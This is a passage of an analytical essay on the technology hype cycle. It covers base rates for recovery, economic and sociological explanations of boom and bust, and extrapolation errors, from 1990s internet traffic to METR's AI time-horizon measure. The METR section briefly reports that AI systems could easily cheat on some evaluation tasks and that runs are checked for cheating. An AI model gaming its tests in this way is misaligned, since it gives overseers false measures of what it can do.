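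The book's own example has the same problem. The British supermarkets Safeway and Tesco both introduced loyalty cards. Safeway dropped its scheme and a smaller competitor eventually bought the company, while Tesco kept its own and became the world's third-largest retailer. In hindsight Safeway gave up too soon, but Davidson also says that it had not made enough use of the information its cards collected, whereas Tesco used it to change its prices and stock. Safeway might have gained little from keeping its scheme longer if it had still underused the data.

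Defending the hype cycle as a buying guide therefore means conceding that it can't predict whether a particular technology will recover. That is a big concession for a book that, in Davidson's words, claims to offer "a proven way to anticipate the future of innovation". The curve can also mislead buyers about timing. According to The Economist, cloud computing had neither euphoria nor a bust, so a company that waited for the trough before buying it would still not have bought it.

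### How likely recovery is

Forecasters can still get a base rate from the counts, which is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. The Economist estimates that a fifth of technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come back. Out of 100 technologies, then, 20 would fall into the trough and recover. Those 20 are four in ten of all that fell in, so 20 / 0.4 = 50 technologies would have fallen in, and 30 of them would have stayed there. The other 50 would have had no trough because they succeeded without one, faded early or were still on the way up.

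A technology in the trough then has a 20 / 50, or 40%, chance of recovery. This figure depends only on the six-in-ten estimate, while the other numbers also assume that both estimates describe the same set of technologies. The table shows how much the answer changes under different assumptions. Only the first row comes from The Economist, and the others are invented.

| Assumption | Recover | Don't recover | Chance of recovery |
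|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist's estimates are right | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| A third of the apparent failures are just slow, or came back under another name | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| A quarter of the apparent recoveries never led to much real use | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| The technology has already spent five years in the trough, and half of those that recover do so sooner | 10 | 30 | 25% |

The last row matters because people often argue that a technology is due for a recovery after a long slump. If the technologies that recover tend to do so early, a long stay in the trough is a bad sign.

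Being in the trough is therefore a poor reason to expect a technology to recover. Supporters of Bitcoin and blockchain have often argued this way, but on The Economist's figures the prediction would be wrong more often than right.

Anyone who expects a technology to recover needs evidence about that particular technology. In 1992 Howard Fosdick published a graph similar to the hype cycle, in which publicity peaked well before a technology became useful, and suggested looking for early users who could say "it works, because it worked for us." Suppose that technologies that will recover are three times as likely to have such users as those that won't. Finding such users then raises the odds of recovery from 40:60 to 120:60, a probability of 67%, with no contribution from the shape of the curve.

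The base rate can mislead just as badly if a forecaster relies on it alone. In 2024 The Economist reported that only 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. It called "easy come, easy go" a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle. But use of ChatGPT kept growing. This doesn't refute the six-in-ten base rate, which allows for some recoveries, but it shows why a forecaster should also look at how many people are using the technology.

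"It is at the peak, therefore it will crash" is a somewhat better argument. In the example, 50 of the 100 technologies fell into the trough, so at least 50 must have been at the peak. The chance that a technology at the peak crashed is therefore between 50% (if all 100 were there) and 100% (if only 50 were). But the argument is partly true by definition, because a high point counts as a peak only if expectations later fall from it. A fair test would use only the placements analysts made at the time, and would count a peak placement as a miss if expectations kept rising.

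A crash also isn't always permanent. Only 30 of the 100 technologies fell into the trough and stayed there, so the chance that a technology at the peak will crash for good is between 30% and 60%. *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line* (2025), a blog post, puts the share of technologies at the peak that ever reach mainstream adoption at only 31%, and the average wait at more than seven years, but doesn't explain where these numbers come from. The 31% is hard to reconcile with The Economist's figures, under which 40% would recover even if every technology at the peak fell into the trough. Both could be right only if many technologies disappear between the peak and the trough, or if the two sources define adoption differently.

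Given these figures, a claim that AI agents are at the peak of the hype cycle is a good reason to expect disappointment with them, but not to expect them to stop improving.

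## Why enthusiasm peaks before the technology does

There are at least six explanations for why expectations of a technology peak early, and how much people can learn about the technology from disappointment with it depends on which explanations apply. Some concern news coverage, while others concern forecasts, share prices or companies' returns, so several could be true of the same technology at once.

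### Excitement plus maturity

Gartner explains the hype curve as the sum of a bell curve for early excitement and an S-curve for the technology's maturity. Linden and Fenn argue that most technologies follow this pattern because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology".

When a bell curve of excitement is added to an S-curve of expectations based on real results, the trough is deepest if the results arrive long after the excitement has faded. Suppose excitement peaks at 100 in year 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so that it has almost gone by year 7, while the S-curve rises to 80 with an initial growth rate of 1 a year. If the S-curve is halfway up in year 9, the total falls from 100 to about 12 in year 7 and then climbs back towards 80. If it is halfway up in year 4, the total falls from about 120 to about 80 and stays there, so there is no trough. This would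 explain why fast technologies seem to skip it.

This explanation assumes the bell-shaped curve without explaining it. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) try to explain the curve by dividing expectations into emotional and logical ones. Emotional expectations spread quickly because they need little evidence and people can attach their own meanings to them, but people also abandon them quickly. Logical expectations take longer to form because somebody has to work out what the technology will do. Early on, this takes a lot of effort and the results are uncertain, so people rely on their feelings. Shi and Herniman argue that people are optimistic at this stage because they tend to take risks when a gain is unlikely.

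Shi and Herniman draw on a study by Alkemade and Suurs of several thousand public statements about alternative fuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. Positive statements outnumbered negative ones and followed something like a hype cycle. But for natural gas and hydrogen, the number of specific or short-term statements also rose and fell sharply at the start, and became steadily high only several years later. Shi and Herniman associate such statements with logical expectations, which they predict will grow slowly. If logical expectations can also boom and collapse, emotion can't be the whole explanation.

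### Attention follows news

Another possibility is that change attracts people's attention. A newspaper will report that a robot has learned to fold shirts, but not that it can still fold them a year later. If coverage is proportional to how much a technology improved over the past year, it peaks at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then declines even though the technology is still improving.

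Under this explanation, attention fades towards zero and never recovers, which fairly describes what happens to very successful technologies. Linden and Fenn say that once thousands of companies and millions of people use a technology, the hype typically disappears and only a few specialist magazines still cover it.

The timing of the peak is harder to explain. Fosdick (1992), in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, describes IBM's database software, DB2. IBM announced it in 1983 and released it in 1985, but it became usable only in 1987 and took until 1990 to dominate its market. Public attention was greatest between 1983 and 1985, before companies could do much with it. Had attention followed the growth in use, it would have peaked in the late 1980s. Linden and Fenn likewise treat a peak at or after the inflection point as an exception, found in extremely fast technologies such as instant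 messaging and text messaging.

The explanation that journalists respond to change predicts little if "change" can mean either absolute or percentage growth, depending on when attention peaked. On a logistic curve, percentage growth is highest at the very start, which would put the peak in attention at launch, while absolute growth is highest at the midpoint, which would put it later.

Fosdick, who worked as an industry analyst, instead emphasises money. The trade press needs striking headlines. Organisers pay analysts well for talks about the latest trends, but a talk on mature software doesn't pay, even if it would help thousands of users. Vendors use fashionable terms because their customers look for them. These motives explain why technologies attract attention before they are useful and lose it once they are. But Fosdick offers only a few cases and concedes that the article cannot verify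 the curve quantitatively.

### People extrapolate

Expectations can also peak early if people simply assume that current growth will continue. In the following illustration, capability follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, and x is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, so capability is Kx. Its current growth rate is r(1 − x). Observers see this rate, don't know about the ceiling, and project the rate h years ahead. They therefore expect a capability of

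E = K x exp(rh(1 − x))

As the technology improves, x rises, which pushes E up. But the growth rate falls at the same time, and because observers project it over h years, a small fall in the rate has a large effect on E. Differentiating shows which effect is stronger:

dE/dx = K exp(rh(1 − x)) (1 − rhx)

The sign of E's derivative depends only on the last bracket, so E rises while x is below 1/(rh), peaks at 1/(rh), and then falls. When x = 1, growth has stopped, so the exponential equals 1 and observers correctly expect K.

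If r is 0.5 a year, capability initially doubles about every 17 months. With h = 8 years, the peak comes at x = 1/4, and its height is 0.25 × e³, or about five times the ceiling. The table measures time from the point when capability is at 1% of the ceiling.

| Year | Capability now, as a share of the ceiling | Capability expected in 8 years, in multiples of the ceiling | Actual capability 8 years later, in multiples of the ceiling |
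|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 4.8 | 10% | 3.66 | 0.86 |
| 7.0 | 25% | 5.02 | 0.95 |
| 9.2 | 50% | 3.69 | 0.98 |
| 11.4 | 75% | 2.04 | 0.99 |
| 13.6 | 90% | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 18.4 | 99% | 1.03 | 1.00 |

Between years 7 and 11.4, expectations fall by 59% while capability triples. The observers are right to lower their forecasts, because the old ones were far too high. But anyone who saw only the forecasts might conclude that the technology was getting worse.

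The longer the horizon h, the earlier and higher expectations peak. With h = 2, they rise smoothly to the ceiling without peaking. With h = 4, they peak at the inflection point, reaching 1.4 times the ceiling. With h = 20, they peak when the technology is at 10% of its ceiling, reaching about 810 times the ceiling. People who make claims about the distant future should therefore become overexcited earlier, and by much more, than people deciding what to buy next year.

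The peak in expectations also depends on how people extrapolate. If they project the same absolute gain each year instead of the same percentage, they expect K(x + rhx(1 − x)). With r = 0.5 and h = 8, expectations peak when the technology is at 62.5% of its ceiling, after the inflection point, and they reach only 1.6 times the ceiling. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, so many may extrapolate more like this. Expectations would peak as early as they do in Gartner's hype cycle only if enough influential people projected constant percentage growth.

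Extrapolation produces a peak in expectations but no trough to recover from, because expectations fall towards the ceiling from above and never drop below it. It also explains only half of Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run. Amara thought that they underestimate the long run, but the extrapolated projections are always too high and get worse as the horizon lengthens. The observers also never learn from their earlier errors, which is implausible.

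*Diagnostic Bubbles* (2018), by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, models share prices when investors overreact to news while gradually learning what an asset is worth. Some investors treat a rising price as evidence of value, and others buy to resell. Prices first react too little, then overshoot, then crash. In this model, the pattern depends on the overreaction and would not occur if the same investors had rational expectations.

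### Booms and crashes without irrationality

Other economists have shown that expectations can overshoot even if nobody is being foolish. In *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes*, Zeira (1997) models a company whose dividends are growing but will stop growing on an unknown date. Each year that growth continues, investors can rule out another possible stopping date, so they expect higher dividends than before and the share price rises. When growth stops, the price falls at once because it had included the chance of further growth.

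The crash can be large even if investors value the share correctly throughout, given what they know. Suppose the interest rate is 5%, dividends grow at 10% a year, and growth has a constant 20% chance per year of ending. While growth lasts, the share is worth (5 + 20) / (5 + 20 − 10) = 1.67 times what it would be worth if growth had just ended. When growth does end, the price therefore falls by 40%, although the dividend hasn't fallen.

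Zeira applies this to technical progress that raises the amount of capital an economy can use productively. Firms keep investing and learn where the ceiling is only when they hit it. Share prices then peak at the ceiling, whereas forecasts in the extrapolation example peaked at a quarter of it. In Zeira's model, the crash is evidence that growth has ended, but only growth in firms' capital and profits, not in what the technology can do.

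In another of Zeira's models, the crash is unrelated to technology. Buying shares becomes cheaper, perhaps because of deregulation, and a new group of people of unknown size enters the market. Prices rise as long as newcomers keep arriving and crash when they run out. But firms are still building up capital, so prices gradually climb back to their earlier high. This gives the full shape of the hype cycle, with a peak, a trough and a recovery.

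Zeira's evidence is that prices after a crash are often still higher than before the boom, which would be odd if the boom had been pure mania. After Chile began liberalising its financial markets in 1974, its inflation-adjusted share prices rose from 100 at the end of 1975 to 1,020 in June 1980. By early 1983 they had fallen 60% to 400, still four times their starting value. This supports overshooting but doesn't rule out irrationality, and Zeira accepts that mass psychology intensifies both booms and crashes.

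The best-known model of this kind is specifically about new technologies. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) argues that a new technology's success can bring share prices down. At first only a few small firms use the technology, so its failure would barely affect the rest of the economy, and investors can protect themselves by holding other shares. As adoption across the whole economy becomes likely, holding other shares offers less protection, because the technology's failure would hurt almost everyone. Investors then demand a higher return for the risk, which lowers share prices. Good news about the technology still pushes prices up, but eventually the extra risk outweighs it.

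In this model, prices reach their lowest point when wide adoption becomes certain. Pástor and Veronesi date that moment to 2002 for the internet and about 1857 for American railways. Around both dates, share prices fell, and shares in the new technology became more volatile and moved more closely with the market. Pástor and Veronesi also point to a selection effect. Historians study technological revolutions knowing that they happened, but investors at the time did not know they would, so nobody could have predicted the bubble that is visible afterwards.

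Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran Pástor and Veronesi's model with the original code and found that its bubble depends on an artificial assumption. In the main version, the economy has a single, fixed date on which to adopt the technology or reject it for good. Just before that date, a little good news can switch the outcome from permanent rejection to immediate adoption, so the risk jumps and prices fall. If firms can instead adopt whenever it is worthwhile, good news only brings the expected date a little closer, so the risk rises gradually and prices climb throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had reported that this flexible version behaved very similarly, but for it they showed the ratio of share prices to the book value of firms' assets, which does rise and fall, rather than the prices themselves.

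The dotcom crash doesn't fit the mechanism well either. Gutierrez and Ready found that profitability fell steeply along with prices, but if success had brought prices down, they should have fallen while firms' prospects were still improving. Among companies held by five AI-focused funds, they found that prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. They conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, the rising odds of wide adoption probably won't be the cause.

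Rational investors can also be wrong about the technology itself. In *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (2023), Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel model investors who each have some private information and watch what the others do. A boom and bust occurs when the technology is unproductive but early information about it is too optimistic. Investors copy each other's enthusiasm, and the bust corrects their mistake.

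A share price chart therefore can't show whether a crash means that growth has ended (Zeira), that the technology is about to be used everywhere (Pástor and Veronesi), or that it never worked well (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel).

### Promises that compete for money

Sociologists focus more on the people making the promises. Borup, Brown and colleagues describe expectations partly as "wishful enactments of a desired future" in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006). This is the "performative" force mentioned earlier. Brown and Michael say in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that this force matters most before a product reaches the market, when the product has not yet proved useful but somebody must keep paying for it.

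Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, explains how enthusiasm for a new field builds to a peak. The field has no results to show, so its supporters must offer a vision of the future, and they compete with other fields for money and allies. A modest promise attracts too little interest, so exaggeration is almost necessary. Once investors, regulators and patients have joined in, researchers are obliged to deliver results, and backers who have staked their reputations need the promise to remain credible.

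Drawing on earlier work by Harro van Lente, Brown argues that these obligations make the fall abrupt. As problems accumulate, supporters have to sound more confident to keep everyone committed. Eventually the effort becomes too great and expectations collapse. The public peak may therefore come well after insiders begin to have doubts.

Brown's main example is the transplantation of animal organs into people, which seemed "just around the corner" to policymakers in the 1990s. One member of the British regulator recalled that a prominent scientist had raised expectations unrealistically and that few people had realised how long the work would take. Supporters found it increasingly hard to reconcile poor results in animals with the promise of unlimited organs. Then the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding almost overnight from Imutran, the British company doing the research.

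In 2022, after the collapse, surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient for the first time, though the patient survived only two months. The original timetable had been too optimistic, but the withdrawal of funding didn't prove that the research was a dead end.

Under this explanation, enthusiasm peaks and suddenly falls, but does not automatically recover. Brown says that disappointed supporters often move to newer fields that have not yet let anyone down. A field can get another chance, as stem cell research did after earlier hopes were discredited, but it needs new promises. That may be one reason the entries on Gartner's charts change names so often.

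Enthusiasm and confidence grow with distance from the laboratory, as the explanation also predicts. Brown compares scientific papers, which usually include some doubts and alternative interpretations, with press releases about the same work, which leave most of them out. If people were simply extrapolating from the data, researchers should be at least as excited as everyone else, because they see the most data.

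Exaggeration harms people who had little part in producing it. Iceland's government encouraged citizens to buy shares in deCODE, a company using the country's genetic records, before it was listed on a stock exchange. After the listing, the shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

### Returns that wait for reorganisation

The remaining explanation applies more to the trough than to the peak. Companies often have to retrain staff, redesign processes and clean up their data before a technology pays off. This work is an investment, but accounts mostly record it as a cost because it doesn't produce a physical asset, such as a new machine.

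A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a day. It buys new software and moves ten of them to redesigning its work. Output falls to 90 units a day, so measured productivity falls by 10%. This measure leaves out the better way of working that the ten are developing. The following year, all 100 workers are back in production and make 120 units a day. Measured productivity rises by 33%, from 90 to 120, although the real improvement is 20%, from 100 to 120.

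Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how this affects a whole economy when a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, arrives. Official figures understate productivity growth while firms make these invisible investments and overstate it later, when the investments pay off, so a graph of the error dips and then rises, like the letter J. The three economists estimated that correcting for investments tied to computer hardware and software would raise the official level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%, so the error was still large decades after companies began buying computers.

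The J-curve describes measured productivity and doesn't directly explain expectations. But executives who judge a technology by its returns will be disappointed during the dip and pleased during the rise. This account fits the evidence for generative AI's trough better than the other explanations, since that evidence was mostly about companies' poor returns while use and investment kept growing.

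It can also become an excuse, because a manager can describe any failed project as an investment that hasn't paid off yet. Ruling this out requires checking that companies are actually reorganising and that those that started first are the first to see returns. If early adopters have reorganised thoroughly and still gain nothing after several years, the technology probably isn't very useful to them.

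### Telling the explanations apart

The table compares the explanations. Only two of them, excitement plus maturity and the arrival of new investors, can each account for a peak, a trough and a recovery on its own.

| Explanation | What peaks, and when | Is there a trough? | What a fall suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement plus maturity | Expectations, when excitement does | Yes, if results come late enough | Excitement has faded |
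| Attention follows news | Coverage, at the inflection point | No, coverage fades away | Absolute growth is slowing |
| Extrapolation | Forecasts, earlier for longer horizons | No, forecasts settle at the ceiling | Percentage growth is slowing |
| Unknown limit (Zeira) | Share prices, at the limit | A crash, but no recovery | Profits have stopped growing |
| New investors (Zeira) | Share prices, when newcomers run out | Yes | No new buyers are arriving |
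| Rising risk (Pástor and Veronesi) | Share prices, shortly before wide adoption | Yes, if the adoption date is fixed | Wide adoption is close |
| Herding (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel) | Investment, before investors learn the truth | A bust, but no recovery | The technology is unproductive |
| Competing promises | Public claims, just before they collapse | A collapse, and recovery only with new promises | Supporters can't sustain the claims |
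| Reorganisation | Nothing | Yes, in measured returns | Companies are still adapting |

A combination of causes is more plausible than any single explanation. Extrapolation or competing promises could cause the peak, and slow reorganisation could then cause the trough. This would explain the usual hype cycle without assuming a separate wave of emotion. It would also mean that commentators and investors drive the peak, while corporate buyers drive the trough.

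Forecasts for different time horizons would help to separate the explanations, and may be the easiest evidence to collect. If extrapolation is responsible, 20-year forecasts should peak earlier and much higher than five-year forecasts from the same people. If excitement simply rises and fades, forecasts for all horizons should peak at about the same time.

Comparing insiders with outsiders would test the sociologists' account. If it is right, researchers' private forecasts should start to fall while public claims are still rising. Anonymous forecasts recorded at the time would be much better evidence than interviews after a collapse, because hindsight can make people remember doubts they didn't have. One of Brown's interviewees acknowledged being "wise after the event".

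Share prices are most usefully compared with profits, as in Gutierrez and Ready's test. A fall in prices while profits are still rising would support Pástor and Veronesi, whereas a fall when profits level off would support Zeira. In the dotcom crash, profitability dropped steeply, which doesn't closely match either account. It looks more like investors discovering they had been too optimistic about the firms. But the internet kept growing, so even a correct judgement that dotcom companies were overvalued was a poor guide to the technology's prospects.

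### What a fall in enthusiasm says about capability

In most of these explanations, expectations can fall while capability is still rising, because excitement fades, newcomers run out, promises collapse and companies take time to adapt whether or not the technology is improving. In the extrapolation example, capability quadruples after expectations begin to fall, and the fall shows only that percentage growth has slowed.

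The main exceptions are Zeira's unknown limit, where the crash comes because growth has stopped, and herding, where the technology was poor all along. A forecaster should therefore give a fall in enthusiasm some weight, but less if enthusiasm often falls while technologies are still improving. To use invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a technology has stopped improving, and that expectations fall in 90% of such cases. If expectations also fall in 60% of the cases where the technology is still improving, a fall raises the 20% to only 27%. If they fall in just 10% of those cases, it rises to 69%.

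A fall in enthusiasm can also cause a slowdown. Capability may stop rising because investors expected it to stop and withdrew their money, as Novartis did from Imutran. This isn't inevitable, as shown by the fuel cell researchers who carried on after their field's collapse. Such a slowdown is most likely when a field depends on a few backers and has no income of its own, so a forecaster should check who is funding the work and whether they have stopped.

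Rising enthusiasm is equally weak evidence that progress is accelerating. In the extrapolation example, expectations rise almost tenfold in the first seven years, while the growth rate of capability falls by about a quarter.

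## Choosing the measure and the years to extrapolate

A fall in enthusiasm is little evidence of a change in capability, so a forecaster has to measure capability or adoption directly. The forecaster must choose a quantity to follow and a year to start from, and these choices can determine most of the forecast. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies built enormous networks because they trusted a growth rate that had held for only two years. Forecasts of AI still depend heavily on whether the data start in 2019 or 2023.

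### Scores that stop at 100%

AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, usually report the percentage that a system gets right. This percentage can't go above 100, so its growth has to slow even if the systems keep improving at the same pace. In the invented example below, the number of right answers for every wrong one grows by a factor of 2.7 each year.

| Year | Score | Gain over the year, in points | Right answers for every wrong one |
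|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | | 0.37 |
| 1 | 50% | 23 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 73% | 23 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 88% | 15 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 95% | 7 | 20 |
| 5 | 98% | 3 | 55 |

In year 2, a forecaster who extends the latest gain will expect 96% in year 3 and an impossible 119% in year 4. By year 5 the yearly gain has shrunk to 3 points, and another forecaster could announce a plateau. Both could avoid these mistakes by following the odds, in the last column, which grow steadily.

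The odds become unreliable near the top, though. On a test with 100 questions, going from 98 to 99 right answers doubles the odds but depends on a single question. Some questions are also faulty. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it dropped 15 of the original 170 and rewrote the definitions of 40 others, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or AI systems could easily cheat. If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a system that gets everything right will score only 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

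One way around saturation is to combine many benchmarks into one scale, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

Another option is to use a quantity with no built-in maximum, such as internet traffic in terabytes or a time horizon in hours. Growth in these can still run into a limit that isn't visible in the units. According to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001), the number of modems in the United States increased by about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, to over 150,000. At that rate there would have been about 200 billion by the end of 2000, or some 700 for every American. Growth in the 1970s seems to have been 25 to 30% a year, as forecasters around 1970 had predicted.

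### Parts and wholes

A forecaster can also go wrong by measuring one part of a system and drawing conclusions about all of it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's 1998 report *The Emerging Digital Economy*, the price of a given amount of processing power fell by a factor of 67 between 1991 and 1997. Yet a household with the most common kind of modem still needed 46 minutes to download a three-and-a-half-minute video clip. A faster processor would not have helped, because the delay was in the phone line.

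The same arithmetic applies to work. If a share p of a job speeds up by a factor s and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI speeds up 80% of a job, and the speed of that part doubles every year. After one year the whole job goes 1.7 times as fast, after two years 2.5 times, and after four years 4 times. It can never go more than 5 times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before. Someone who measured only the 80% would see exponential growth even as the employer saw the speed of the whole job level off.

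### The internet that doubled every 100 days

In 1998, the Department of Commerce wrote, "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." It credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest operators of the internet's backbone, the long-distance links that connect smaller networks. By then the figure was out of date. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003), a telecoms industry report later found that the department's numbers came from data that ended in 1996.

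Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, compiled the best record of actual traffic growth. Traffic on the US backbone rose from 16.3 terabytes in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, as the World Wide Web spread. That is a 92-fold increase, or a doubling every 112 days, so the famous claim was nearly right for this period. From 1997 on, traffic only about doubled each year, as it had in the early 1990s.

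The table starts from the 1,500 terabytes of December 1996 and compares the measured traffic with a forecast that doubles every 100 days.

| December | Measured traffic, terabytes a month | Forecast, terabytes a month | Forecast divided by measured traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 | 5–8 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 | 30–47 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3.0 million | 190–300 |
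| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 38 million | 1,100–1,900 |

After four years the forecast is more than a thousand times too high. That error is far larger than the uncertainty in the measurements, which is less than a factor of two.

The claim's meaning had also changed as it spread. Odlyzko (2010), in *Re: off-topic*, an email to a list of network engineers, explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, but the press and the public took them to mean traffic on the whole internet. At a conference in 1998, an industry insider asked a UUNET executive about traffic and got an answer about capacity, and neither of them noticed the difference.

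Capacity and traffic can grow at very different rates. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that traffic on the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States grew by 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while capacity grew by 165% a year. Over the whole period, traffic increased about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold. Operators were buying capacity to get faster connections as well as to carry more data.

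Investors then applied the internet's growth rate to all long-distance communication, which Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, lists as one of two fundamental mistakes behind the telecoms crash. (The other was the growth rate itself.) At the end of 1997 the internet had only about 10% of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks. Phone calls had 45% and were growing by 10% a year, while private lines and other business data services had the remaining 45% and were growing by 40%. If the internet doubled each year and the other two kept their rates, total demand after four years would be

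0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

times its starting level. Odlyzko's estimate of the actual increase by the end of 2001 is also about fourfold. Over the same four years, companies laid five times as many miles of fibre, and new equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold.

Some of the unused fibre was laid for good reason. As Laser Focus World explains, digging the trench costs far more than the fibre, so it makes sense to lay plenty of spare strands. But by early 2003 only about a tenth of the fibres carried any traffic, and on those only about a tenth of the channels were in use.

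A simple calculation could have exposed the error. Coffman and Odlyzko worked out that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, every American user would have been receiving about 5 million bits a second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most people's modems could receive at most 28,000 bits a second. Extrapolating a growth rate backwards is just as useful. In 2000, UUNET's chief scientist claimed that the company's network had consistently grown tenfold each year. Odlyzko showed that UUNET would then have had almost no network in mid-1994, with a thousandth of its 1997 capacity.

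Many engineers knew that the claimed growth rate was wrong. Odlyzko's *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths* collects recollections from people who worked on networks then. Veterans at large companies could see that traffic was roughly doubling each year, but some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and others found the claim useful when asking for bigger budgets. Newcomers at small companies had often seen their own traffic explode, so they found the claim believable. A forecaster given a growth rate should therefore ask who measured it and on what.

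### Choosing the first year

Even with Coffman and Odlyzko's data, a forecaster at the end of 1996 could have reached very different conclusions depending on which years they used.

| Years used | Doubling time | Forecast for December 2000, terabytes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 363 days | 24,000 |
| 1990–1996 | 208 days | 200,000 |
| 1994–1996 | 112 days | 13 million |
| *Measured* | | *20,000–35,000* |

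The usual advice is to use as long a period as possible, so that a short burst has less influence. Here that gives a forecast six to ten times too high, which is much better than 13 million times but could still bankrupt a company. Ignoring the two most recent years gives the best forecast, but nobody could recommend that as a general rule, because it would have failed badly if the Web had permanently changed the growth rate.

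The forecaster needed to judge why growth had sped up and whether the cause would last. The Web gave millions of people a reason to go online, but their joining was a one-time source of growth. Supply mattered too, since in some places traffic slowed in 1997 partly because manufacturers couldn't deliver equipment that was fast enough. Without a good reason to prefer one period, it is safer to publish forecasts based on several. It also helps to choose the periods before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough starting years can find one that gives the desired answer.

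### How METR measures a time horizon

AI forecasters face the same choices with METR's time horizon. To construct it, METR starts with 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories). It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and typically collects about four attempts per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded or there was no usable measurement, so METR uses an expert's estimate.

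Next, an AI system attempts each task, usually six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and then fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the human time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable system, and a higher β means its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. At the time horizon, p is 50%, so the logarithm of the odds is zero and t = 2^(α/β).

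A hypothetical system with α = 6, β = 1 and t in minutes has a time horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. It succeeds on 73% of tasks that take a person half that long and 27% of tasks that take twice that long. For an 80% chance of success, its user would have to keep to tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length, and a model may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. An earlier estimate put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who already knows which tasks it can do will therefore find it much more reliable than the 50% suggests.

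METR plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian note, METR estimates the horizons without using the release dates, so the exponential growth comes from the data rather than the method.

### What the first year does to an AI forecast

METR's January revision puts the doubling time at 196.5 days when measured from 2019, 130.8 from 2023 and 88.6 from 2024. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long it will take for the time horizon of AI systems to grow from 16 hours to a working month, or 167 hours. That requires log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings, which would take 1.8 years at the slowest rate, 1.2 at the middle one and 0.8 at the fastest.

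A good argument for starting in 2023 is that it avoids mixing old and new scores. METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on its new tasks, so the line from 2019 combines their old scores with new scores for later models. Starting in 2024 gives more weight to recent methods of training AI, but it leaves fewer models and risks repeating the mistake of 1996.

The estimated doubling time depends on the tasks as well as the years. On METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days, and on the new set it is 131. Some of the difference may be because METR re-tested fewer models, but the estimates for individual models also changed. The estimate for the original version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Opus therefore went from 54 times GPT-4's time horizon to 91 times, although neither model had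 changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and considers them an improvement overall.

### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the measure can still saturate, because METR can estimate a horizon only if it has tasks long enough that systems fail at them. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated horizon of 16 hours or more and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, which is why METR warned about estimates above that length.

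The table shows how many years it would take to get from different points in this interval to 167 hours.

| Time horizon now | Doubling every 196.5 days | Every 130.8 days | Every 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 16 hours | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 55 hours | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Uncertainty about the model's current time horizon affects this forecast slightly more than the choice of doubling time does. The doubling time would matter more in a longer forecast, because its effect grows with every doubling.

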